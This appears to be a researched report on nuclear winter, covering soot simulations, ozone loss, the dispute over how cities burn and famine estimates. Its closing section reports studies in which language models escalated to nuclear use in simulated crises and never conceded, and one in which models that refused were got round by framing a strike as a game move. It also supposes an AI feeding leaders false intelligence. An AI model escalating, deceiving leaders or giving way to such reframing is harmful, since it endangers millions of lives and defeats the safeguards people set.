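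The planet's average surface temperature fell by about 9°C. The continents cooled much more than the oceans, which store heat, and for up to three summers much of North America and Eurasia was at least 20°C colder than usual. In the second summer the freezing line ran as far south as northern Texas. At the point in Iowa that Coupe and colleagues examined, the night-time temperature rose above freezing only once in two years. In China, only the southeast stayed above freezing in summer.

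Rainfall decreased because a dimmer, colder surface evaporates less water and drives weaker storms. Global rainfall was lowest three to four years after the war, down by 58% in WACCM4 and 47% in ModelE. The summer monsoon in southern Asia collapsed in WACCM4 and did not return for at least seven years. But some deserts, including the Sahara, became wetter. Parts of the Arctic were warmer than normal in the first two winters, though still below freezing, because stronger winds carried in mild air from the Atlantic.

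Clumping made the soot fall out sooner in WACCM4. After ten years, less than 2 Tg remained, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. Even so, the first years were colder in WACCM4, because its soot absorbed more light per gram and the growing clumps scattered more light. The ocean then delayed the recovery. Up to 15 years after the war, with sunlight back to normal, the surface was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before the war.

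Two models with such different particles gave nearly the same cooling, which is good evidence about how the climate would respond to 150 Tg of soot. Coupe and colleagues put that amount into both models, at similar heights and over the same areas, so the agreement doesn't show that a war would produce that much. They also simulated the war only once in WACCM4, because they expected its effects to be much larger than natural variations. That is reasonable for global averages but less so for a single place such as Iowa. Finally, they treated the soot as pure black carbon, but real smoke also contains organic compounds, which made the particles grow and fall out sooner in an earlier simulation.

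### What would a smaller war do?

A hypothetical war between India and Pakistan has become the standard smaller case. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) added 5 Tg of soot to the climate model ModelE, which cooled the simulated planet by about 1.25°C for several years. Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* reports a 9% fall in global rainfall in the second to fourth years. The table compares these results with those for the larger war.

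| | 5 Tg, ModelE | 150 Tg, ModelE | 150 Tg, WACCM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-folding time of the soot | 6 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Global cooling | 1.25°C | About 9°C | About 9°C |
| Fall in global rainfall | 9% | Up to 47% | Up to 58% |

Thirty times as much soot causes only about seven times as much cooling, partly because the first few teragrams (Tg) block the most light per tonne. So if the estimate of 150 Tg is too high, the cooling would shrink by a smaller proportion than the soot.

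Later simulations of the 5 Tg war differ mostly in how long the soot lasts. Michael Mills and colleagues used a version of WACCM4 in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) and got an e-folding time of 8.7 years, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier work. But they kept the particles small. When Coupe and colleagues let the particles clump in the 150 Tg case, the soot fell out faster than in ModelE. Clumping should matter less in a smaller war, because the particles are further apart and collide less often.

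Most of these simulations come from a small group of scientists who have worked together for years, so results from other groups are valuable. Andrea Stenke and colleagues simulated the India-Pakistan war in an unrelated model, SOCOL, for *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict*, because they wondered how realistic the earlier results were. In 2026, another group simulated a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia in *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*. In that simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by 5°C. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, count both among the studies with results similar to their own. But both groups also started with 5 Tg of soot already high in the atmosphere, so they tested only the effects of the soot once it is there, not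 whether burning cities would put it there.

India and Pakistan have also built more weapons since 2007. In 2019 Toon and others simulated a war between the two countries that produced 27 Tg of soot, more than five times the standard case.

### What happens to the ozone layer?

Soot also damages the ozone layer, which lies in the stratosphere and absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the WACCM4 simulation of the 150 Tg case, parts of that layer were more than 100°C hotter than normal for about three years. Heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone and lets more water vapour into the stratosphere, which adds to the loss.

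In *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2021), Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated both wars with fuller chemistry. After 5 Tg of soot, global ozone fell by about 25% and took about 12 years to recover. After 150 Tg, the loss peaked at 75% and lasted 15 years. Researchers of the TTAPS generation had also expected ozone loss, but they predicted less of it and attributed it to nitrogen oxides made in the fireballs of very large bombs.

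Newer work suggests that the figure for the smaller war is too low. Yook and Solomon (2025), in *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, point out that burning cities would also release chlorine and bromine from buildings and products, and both elements destroy ozone. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate that including these elements raises the ozone loss after 5 Tg to about 40%.

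After a large war, the smoke would at first block ultraviolet light as well. Ultraviolet light would become dangerous later, when most of the soot had fallen out but the ozone had not yet recovered. Between 6 and 10 years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would exceed 35. The World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme.

Even so, skin cancer could not plausibly cause human extinction. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 additional deaths over a century after the 5 Tg war, and about 17,000 fewer deaths than normal after the 150 Tg war, because sunlight would be reduced for years. Their estimates assume that people would spend as much time outdoors as before, and exclude deaths from the war and famine. The damage to crops and wild plants could matter more, but nobody has yet quantified it.

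### Which steps have observations tested?

Nobody can test the whole chain without a nuclear war, but nature and past wars have tested parts of it.

The best-tested step is self-lofting, in which smoke absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia, Canada, sent a few tenths of a teragram of smoke to an altitude of about 12 km. Coupe and colleagues report that the smoke absorbed enough sunlight to warm the surrounding air by about 7°C and rose above 20 km within a few weeks. Self-lofting was largely a prediction from models before modern satellites and high-flying aircraft, and this plume showed that it happens.

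Only a few per cent of the Canadian smoke was black carbon, around 0.01 Tg. The 5 Tg case has roughly 500 times as much and the 150 Tg case about 15,000 times as much, which should make the lofting stronger. But the Canadian smoke stayed in the north, so it couldn't test the prediction that soot would spread worldwide. It also didn't test whether smoke from a burning city would reach 12 km in the first place. In the simulations of a 2001 Alberta fire that Toon and colleagues cite, smoke reached the stratosphere because the weather that day was unusually unstable.

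Forest fires also give some evidence on how much smoke rain removes. Fires produce both smoke and carbon monoxide, and rain removes smoke but very little carbon monoxide, so a low ratio of smoke to carbon monoxide shows that rain has removed smoke from the air. Toon and colleagues cite Canadian smoke found in the stratosphere over Florida. Its ratio was within the range measured close to fires, so rain had removed little of the smoke on its way up. In older smoke that had passed through tropical storms, the ratio was several times lower. These measurements support a high value for R if the smoke rises quickly, but they are less helpful for city smoke, which may have a different composition and so collect water differently.

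Volcanic eruptions provide a test of later steps in the modelling. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo led to about 35 Tg of sulphate particles in the stratosphere, with a lifetime of about a year. Climate models reproduce both that lifetime and the global cooling that such eruptions cause. This is good reason to trust the models on how reduced sunlight cools the surface. It is weaker evidence about how long soot would last, because soot rises much higher than sulphate. The models also have to extrapolate, because even the largest eruption of the past 100 years had a far smaller effect than 150 Tg of soot would.

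At the other extreme is the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. According to simulations cited by Coupe and colleagues, its fires put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the atmosphere, leaving too little light for photosynthesis. Many species died out, though some mammals and birds survived. The largest nuclear war that anyone has modelled this way would produce at most a hundredth as much soot. The comparison suggests that a nuclear winter would be much milder, but people might still be unable to feed themselves through it.

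The lack of visible cooling after the city fires of the Second World War is not evidence for or against nuclear winter. Toon and colleagues estimate that the fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki may together have put about 5% as much smoke into the stratosphere as their 5 Tg war. If cooling were proportional to smoke, the fires would have cooled the world by about 0.06°C, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The instruments of the time could not have detected the smoke itself.

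Critics also often cite the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991, whose smoke stayed near the ground. But the heat from those fires was spread out. Each burning well gave off about 300 megawatts, and the wells stood about a kilometre apart. Toon and colleagues put the heat from the Hiroshima firestorm at about 170,000 watts per square metre, more than 500 times the average over the Kuwaiti oil fields. The oil fires show that not every large fire sends black smoke into the stratosphere, and that a firestorm's concentrated heat may be essential.

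The fires are the least tested step. Nobody has measured the soot from a modern city burning after a nuclear explosion, and concrete towers full of plastic may burn very differently from the wooden houses of wartime Japan. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists fire and emissions among the most uncertain parts of the chain. Robock, Xia and Mian, who are convinced that nuclear winter is a real danger, also call the behaviour of fuel and fire in an attacked city a key unknown.

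## Why do estimates of nuclear winter differ so much?

Most of the disagreement about nuclear winter concerns the first few hours after the explosions. Robock and Toon's group and a group at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have both simulated a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 weapons of 15 kilotons explode over cities. Both groups used the same climate model (Hess 2020, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*). Robock and Toon's group found that the planet would cool for more than a decade, while the Los Alamos group found no nuclear winter.

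### Two simulations of the same war

The Robock-Toon study that Hess examines, by Mills and colleagues in 2014, started with the usual 5 Tg of soot at about 9 to 13.5 km instead of simulating fires. They chose that height because smoke had reached similar altitudes in simulations of the burning of Hamburg in the Second World War and of the 2001 forest fire in Alberta. In their model, 60% to 70% of the soot rose into the stratosphere within about two weeks.

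In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) calculated how high the soot would rise instead of assuming a height. Their models covered the fireball, the fires and the rising smoke. They based the fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, because they had good data for it and because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. The simulated war produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 km, and rain soon removed most of it. The effect on global temperature was small, and after five years it was too weak to distinguish from natural variation.

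| | Robock-Toon group | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre of ground | About 350 kg in Indian cities | About 9 kg |
| Type of fire | Firestorm | Many fires merging, with little spread |
| Soot from each kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 1,000 g |
| Soot in the climate model | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height of the soot | 9 to 13.5 km, assumed | Mostly below 9 km, calculated |
| Time for the soot to shrink to 37% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |

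The soot totals are similar only because two large differences nearly cancel. Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot, so 3.7 million tonnes of fuel produced 3.7 Tg. Toon and colleagues assumed that only 2% of it did, so they needed roughly 400 million tonnes of fuel to produce 6.5 Tg. Their estimates of how much fuel would burn therefore differ by a factor of about 100.

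The two simulations also differ in how high the soot rises, which matters more than the total amount. The National Academies cite estimates that the world's wildfires emit between 1.9 and 3.9 Tg of soot in an average year. That is close to the amount in both simulations, yet it causes no nuclear winter because most of it stays too low in the atmosphere.

Reisner and colleagues also ran a test that rules out the climate model as the cause of the disagreement. When they put 5 Tg of soot between 9 and 13 km, as the other group had, their simulated changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those in the earlier studies.

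### The objections and the reply

In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected mainly that Reisner and colleagues had simulated the wrong kind of fire. Hess summarises both the comment and the reply from Los Alamos. A firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, at least half the buildings burning at once, light winds and a burning area of more than about 1.3 km². The Atlanta suburb had less than a quarter of the necessary fuel, and less than a tenth of what Toon and colleagues had estimated for any of the Indian and Pakistani targets.

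Reisner and three colleagues answered with two new simulations. Raising the fuel load to 40 kg per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kg, near the top of Toon's range, increased it about sixfold, because the fire used up the oxygen around it faster than fresh air could flow in. They added that their original total was 10 to 100 times too high because it assumed all the fuel turned into soot. With that correction, even the sixfold increase would give about 0.2 to 2 Tg of soot. But that factor comes from burning vegetation, which makes much less soot than oil or plastic.

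*Reply to Comment by Robock et al* concedes that the simulated fire was not a firestorm, but argues that a firestorm is unlikely in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Concrete doesn't burn, and when a blast knocks down a concrete building, the rubble can smother the flammable material inside.

This is a reasonable argument for less fire, though probably not for a hundred times less, because concrete buildings still hold furniture and paper. The National Academies cite a survey of offices in Kanpur, India, in which movable contents made up 88% of the fuel. They also cite an estimate that rubble might reduce the initial fires by up to 30% to 40% in some cases, but say its effect on later fires is unknown. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki don't settle the matter, since only Hiroshima had a firestorm. Most climate studies assume that every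 explosion would lead to a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely.

Robock and colleagues also objected that Reisner's simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes. Reisner and colleagues replied that paper and other thin fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that could rise high, while furniture and timber smoulder later with less lift. This is the least convincing part of their reply. The Hamburg fire was most intense two to three hours after the bombing, and accounts of Hiroshima give a similar timeline, so a 40-minute simulation would have missed the peak of both fires.

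Reisner and colleagues called their simulation a worst case, and it was in two respects. It turned all the fuel into soot and left the buildings standing so that they could burn. But other choices made the result milder. The simulation used a suburb's fuel load, dry air and a short fire, and it left out fires from broken gas pipes and damaged equipment, which reportedly started much of the burning in Hiroshima.

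By late 2019, Reisner had also failed to produce a firestorm in simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago. Either modern American cities don't burn that way, or the model can't produce firestorms. Simulating Hiroshima would be the obvious way to test the model. Robock and colleagues said the Los Alamos results were hard to interpret without evidence that the model could produce a firestorm.

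### How much fuel does a city hold?

The amount of fuel in a city is easier to check than how it would burn, because people can go into buildings and weigh or estimate what is there. According to the National Academies, an inventory of American cities found average loads of 14 to 21 kg per square metre of ground. Estimates for Hiroshima and Hamburg during the Second World War are about 39 kg and 156 kg. All are far below Toon's 350 kg for Indian cities, which are much more crowded.

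Toon's figure rests on an average of 11 tonnes of fuel per person. A later study of Washington, DC, found anything from 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. An average might still be right for a whole country but badly wrong for the districts that a bomb would burn.

The Kanpur surveys allow a rough check of Toon's figure of 350 kg of fuel per square metre of ground. Homes there held about 30 kg per square metre of floor, so buildings nearly 12 storeys high would have to cover the whole city to reach that figure. Five-storey buildings covering 40% of the ground would give 60 kg, which is enough for a firestorm but only about a sixth of Toon's figure. The true load is probably higher than 60 kg, because the surveys date from the early 1990s and leave out vehicles, fuel depots and asphalt, but it would take very large stores of such materials to make up the difference.

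Estimates also differ on how much soot each kilogram of fuel produces. Measurements cited by the National Academies are about 8 g for burning buildings, 0.5 g for forests, and 39 to 53 g for burning oil at sea. Toon's 20 g is therefore plausible if a city contains enough oil and plastic, but high if its fuel is mostly wood and paper.

Using 60 kg of fuel and 8 g of soot in Toon's calculation would reduce the 6.5 Tg to about 0.4 Tg. This estimate is low for the same reason the fuel load is, but it shows how much the case for severe cooling after a small war depends on materials that nobody has surveyed in the cities concerned.

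Los Alamos has since moved closer to its critics on this one point. According to the National Academies, Brown, Koo and Reisner suggested in 2023 that 2.5% of burned city fuel becomes smoke, instead of assuming that all of it becomes soot. Smoke includes particles other than soot, so the two groups' figures still differ, but by far less than before.

### What did a second weapons laboratory find?

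Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100-weapon war with different models and varied the amount of fuel that burned (*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, 2020). With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, close to the Los Alamos figure, the soot fell out quickly and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kg, and 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science reports global cooling of 1 to 1.5°C in that case, close to the 1.25°C that Robock and colleagues found in 2007.

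So both groups could be right about the fire they chose. The 160 kg that Wagman and colleagues used is about what Hamburg contained, and less than half of Toon's figure for India. It is unclear at what fuel load between 10 and 160 kg the smoke starts to reach the stratosphere, and whether real cities hold more or less than that. The rough figure for Kanpur, 60 kg, falls within this range.

Wagman and colleagues found a shorter-lasting effect than the Robock-Toon group did. In the Wagman simulations, soot changed the planet's energy balance for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Wagman and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the make-up of the smoke made the amount of cooling highly uncertain.

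### Does moist air lift the smoke?

Reisner and colleagues simulated their fire in dry air. Robock and colleagues objected that this left out one of the main things that make smoke rise.

A plume keeps rising only while it is warmer than the air around it. Dry air cools by about 10°C for every kilometre it climbs, while the surrounding air is typically about 6°C colder with each kilometre, so a dry plume loses about 4°C of its extra warmth per kilometre. To climb from 1 km to 15 km, near the base of the stratosphere in the tropics, it would have to start about 56°C warmer than its surroundings, and hotter still because all plumes mix with cooler air as they rise. Simulated firestorms produce plumes only about 20 to 30°C warmer than the air at 1 km, so a dry plume would stop well below the stratosphere.

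Moist air can carry soot higher than dry air. As it rises, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the air up further. The same heat drives ordinary thunderstorms to the top of the weather layer. In a repeat simulation of a fire like the one at Los Alamos, soot collected at about 5 km in dry air but rose to 12 km, the base of the stratosphere in that case, at a relative humidity of 70%. It reached that height whenever the humidity was above about 50%.

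This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, because dry air alone could explain why so little of the soot rose. The Robock-Toon group could still be wrong, since clouds that lift soot also produce rain that washes it out, and the simulation of moist air left out this effect. Mills and colleagues assumed that rain removes 20% of the soot. Reisner and colleagues replied that rain might remove more, and agreed that the effect of condensation needs further research.

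Forest fires show that moist plumes can carry smoke very high. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights* describes smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 that reached 16 km. A simulation that included the heat and moisture from the fires reproduced the plume's complex structure. The US Department of Energy's *Modeling Storm Clouds Caused by Extreme Wildfires* reports that researchers have built the first system for simulating such fire-made storm clouds in E3SM, the climate model that the Livermore team used. Researchers could now use similar methods to simulate a burning city, though the result would still depend on how much fuel they assumed.

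### What did the National Academies conclude?

The US Congress asked for an independent review in its defence authorisation act for 2021. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it in June 2025. In the first phase, the committee had access to classified information about how weapons researchers model the smoke. The public report covers each step from the use of the weapons to the effects on society, but not radioactive fallout, which was outside the committee's remit. The committee ran no models of its own and doesn't say how cold any particular war would make the planet.

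It did propose four wars for future studies to simulate:

- a large exchange between major powers, with 2,000 warheads
- a moderate one, with 400
- a regional war, with 150
- a single explosion

The largest of these has fewer than half of the 4,400 explosions in Toon's scenario of a war between the United States and Russia. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, while the committee thinks they would be more likely to use about half. It also wants future scenarios to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. A missile silo in open country has much less around it to burn than a city centre does.

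The committee found the greatest uncertainty at two points in the chain. The first is fire and emissions, the subject of the Los Alamos dispute. The second is how living systems and people would respond, including how farming, trade and governments would cope. Researchers have studied gradual warming in great detail but know much less about how crops and wild species respond to sudden cooling.

Uncertainty also accumulates from one link to the next. To forecast famine, researchers have to guess the number of warheads, then make uncertain estimates of fuel, soot, rain and climate before they can estimate the effect on farms. To limit this, the committee recommended that US agencies coordinate a series of model comparisons. In each, different teams would run their models with the same inputs and work out the highest and lowest plausible results. Those limits would become the fixed inputs for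 the next comparison, so climate modellers could all test the same range of soot even if they disagreed about the fires.

Researchers have repeatedly simulated 5 Tg of soot with different climate models, which provides an informal comparison of those models. Fire models have not been compared in this way. If Los Alamos, Livermore and a university team all simulated the same district of the same city in the same weather, the results would show how much of their disagreement comes from the models and how much from the choice of city.

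Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. The committee's detailed findings are more informative. Its evidence on soot from burning buildings, and its doubts that every explosion would start a mass fire, suggest that the Robock-Toon group's soot estimates are too high. But the committee also warns that most current models of rising smoke can't properly represent moisture and clouds, which is one of the main objections to the Los Alamos result.

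### Do the researchers' employers explain the split?

Ross, who studies the history of the subject, thinks the estimates differ partly because of where the scientists work. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have questioned that finding. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. Such a strike would make little sense if the cooling ruined the attacker's own harvests, even if the enemy couldn't retaliate. He also complains that the laboratories, which have far more money and computing power, don't work with the university scientists.

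The laboratories have an interest in the answer, but that isn't evidence of how much fuel there is in Karachi. The pattern also has an important exception, since Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that firestorms could cool the planet. Ross acknowledges that the university scientists weren't politically neutral either, because many wanted to warn the public about nuclear war. The best protection against bias is for both sides to publish their inputs and run each other's cases, as Reisner and colleagues did when they tested the 5 Tg of soot.

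This is more pressing because the committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to coordinate much of the new research on city fuels and fire. The agency can pay for the work, but it also paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies.

Neither side has given up its position. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos who co-wrote the 2019 reply, told the committee in 2023 that scientists should be "very even handed" about the risk, since it affects national security. Robock, Xia and Mian argued in 2026 that governments are wilfully ignoring the danger.

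One of the newer simulations they cite illustrates the problem with assuming 5 Tg of soot. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates that the region around the border between Ukraine and Russia contains 210 to 450 million tonnes of combustible material. At Toon's soot yield of 2%, producing 5 Tg would require burning about 250 million tonnes, more than half of even the higher estimate. But if each of the 100 weapons burned 13 km², as in Hiroshima, the fires would cover only 0.2% of the region, so that war seems unlikely to produce so much soot.

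### Which conclusions depend on the dispute?

The dispute matters most for a limited war. If the Robock-Toon group is right about the fires, a war between India and Pakistan using 100 small weapons could cool the planet by more than 1°C for years. If Los Alamos is right, the same war would kill enormous numbers of people in those two countries but barely affect the climate elsewhere. Reisner has estimated that attackers would have to hit at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to significantly affect the climate.

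Estimates differ much less on what happens once a large amount of soot is high in the atmosphere. Los Alamos got results similar to its critics' for 5 Tg of soot, and Coupe and colleagues found severe cooling from 150 Tg in two different climate models. Nobody at Los Alamos or Livermore has offered a reason to think that 150 Tg in the stratosphere would be harmless. Estimates of how long the soot would stay up still differ, as the Livermore result shows, but even a few years of such cold would cause several harvests to fail.

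The dispute does affect whether a large war would put 150 Tg of soot there, because that figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the smaller one. If the low figures for fuel and soot, which cut the India-Pakistan estimate about 15-fold, applied equally to American and Russian cities, 150 Tg would become 10 Tg, still twice as much as in the standard small war. If Toon's figures for each weapon are right but the war involves 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400, his 180 Tg would fall proportionally to about 80 Tg. If both changes applied, the total would be only about 5 Tg.

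A large war is more likely than a small one to cool the planet severely, because it could still do so even if it produced much less soot than assumed. But 150 Tg of soot is closer to the worst case than to a best estimate, and quoting the resulting temperatures as the expected outcome of a war between the United States and Russia means assuming that nearly every step goes badly.

Hess argues that disarmament policy should assume the worst case until researchers resolve these problems, because millions of lives are at stake. That is a sensible rule for deciding how hard to try to prevent nuclear war, but it is less suitable for comparing nuclear war with other threats to human survival, since assuming the worst about only one threat would distort the ranking.

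### The United Nations panel

The next major assessment will come from a United Nations scientific panel. The General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2024 setting up the panel to examine the "physical effects and societal consequences" of nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale. Ross expects the panel's study in 2027 and describes it as the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

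The panel has a broader mandate than the National Academies' committee, which had to leave out fallout. The panel is also international, so governments outside the United States may find it easier to trust. But China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained.

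## Could a nuclear war started by AI lead to extinction?

AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling any weapons, by misleading or rushing the people who do. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ask which uses could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to do so soon, because they can't yet compete with existing weapons of mass destruction on cost or numbers. They see much more danger in AI's interaction with nuclear weapons. The warheads already exist, so AI would only have to make someone more likely to use them.

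### How AI could raise the chance of nuclear war

Maas and colleagues consider AI used in nuclear command systems, around them and against them. Inside those systems, AI could help detect an incoming attack. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so nobody can be sure how it would handle one or how often it would raise a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An officer used to a system that was nearly always right might not have questioned the warning.

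AI could also act outside the command systems, by influencing what leaders believe. A misaligned AI, or a person using one, could feed them false intelligence, which RAND listed as one route to a launch. An honest AI could also do harm by speeding up a crisis. If drones and cyber weapons respond within seconds, leaders have less time to find out whether an attack was deliberate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signals that rivals use to keep a crisis stable.

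AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the submarines and mobile missiles that would survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on these forces. If AI became good at finding them in satellite images and sonar data, a country might feel pressure to launch its missiles before losing them. Fear that AI could find them could create the same pressure, even if it couldn't.

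Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. These statements cover only the final decision, so an AI could still write the assessment that a leader reads a few minutes before making it.

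### What do language models do in simulated crises?

Payne had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated at least as far as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons.

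That result may overstate how often weapons were detonated, because the options above tactical use include a threat of strategic attack, which Claude described in one game as "staying below actual nuclear use". Models reached all-out war only three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, raised it to the maximum.

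Payne's more worrying result is that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. Nuclear moves also made the other side back down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, though, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

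The games also pushed the models towards escalation. Players won by gaining territory or knocking out their opponent, and one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant character. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and no humans played them for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice instead of making them compete. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country each model advised. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

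The advice varied between runs, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues note that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Their multiple-choice format left out options such as private negotiation and asking for more information, and they have no human answers to the same questions.

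*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports the highest launch rates. Touchent gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the strike as a move in an academic game. Five of the nine launched in nearly every condition.

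Some of the other models answered differently depending on the language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English but 17% in Japanese. In another version, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93% to 37%. A poor translation of the prompt can't explain that drop.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes them easier to compare.

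| Experiment | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns against another nuclear power | Tactical level or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the final move against an opponent that can't retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

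The same model went from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them, depending on the task, so these experiments can't show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They do show that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another, and that time pressure, which any real nuclear crisis would involve, can be enough to change its behavior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model won't make this kind of catastrophic decision.

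### How many people would starve?

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war could come from hunger, whether or not AI started it. The estimate of more than 5 billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They used climate simulations for six different amounts of soot as input to a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries.

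Xia and colleagues then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, once people had eaten the stored food. They calculated how many people could receive 1,911 calories a day and assumed that everyone else would get nothing.

| Soot | Weapons exploded on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
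| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every row except the last describes a war between India and Pakistan. The often-quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from such a war assumes at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, a larger war than most climate modellers have simulated.

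Calories from the four crops fell by 7% after 5 Tg of soot, by up to 50% after 47 Tg and by about 90% after 150 Tg. Fish catches fell less, but fish supply too little of the world's food to replace the lost crop calories.

The study used population figures from 2010, when the countries it covered had 6.7 billion people. Even in the worst case, about 1.4 billion of them would still have food. If all 360 million direct deaths came from that group, about a billion people would remain, more than 20,000 times the highest published estimate of a minimum viable population.

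### Which assumptions drive the death toll?

Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop, that people would eat half of the grain that normally feeds livestock, and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. The trade assumption greatly affects the death toll. Under these assumptions, 2.5 billion people starve with 47 Tg of soot. The same harvests would feed everyone if countries shared their food equally and people wasted none and ate all the crops meant for animals, so politics would be as much a cause of the deaths as the cold.

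Other omissions make the estimate too low. The crop model assumes that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and working machinery, and leaves out damage from ultraviolet light, fallout and killing frosts. But the 150 Tg case starts from an amount of soot that may be far too high, given the dispute over how cities burn.

A later study, *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025), used a different model to simulate maize under six nuclear war scenarios, and included the effects of ultraviolet light. PreventionWeb reports that production fell by 7% to 80%, close to the range Xia and colleagues found. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Xia worked on both.

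Crop models may also be unreliable in such conditions. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026), nobody has calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers have begun growing plants in chambers that imitate these conditions, but haven't finished the experiments.

### Could people grow enough food without much sunlight?

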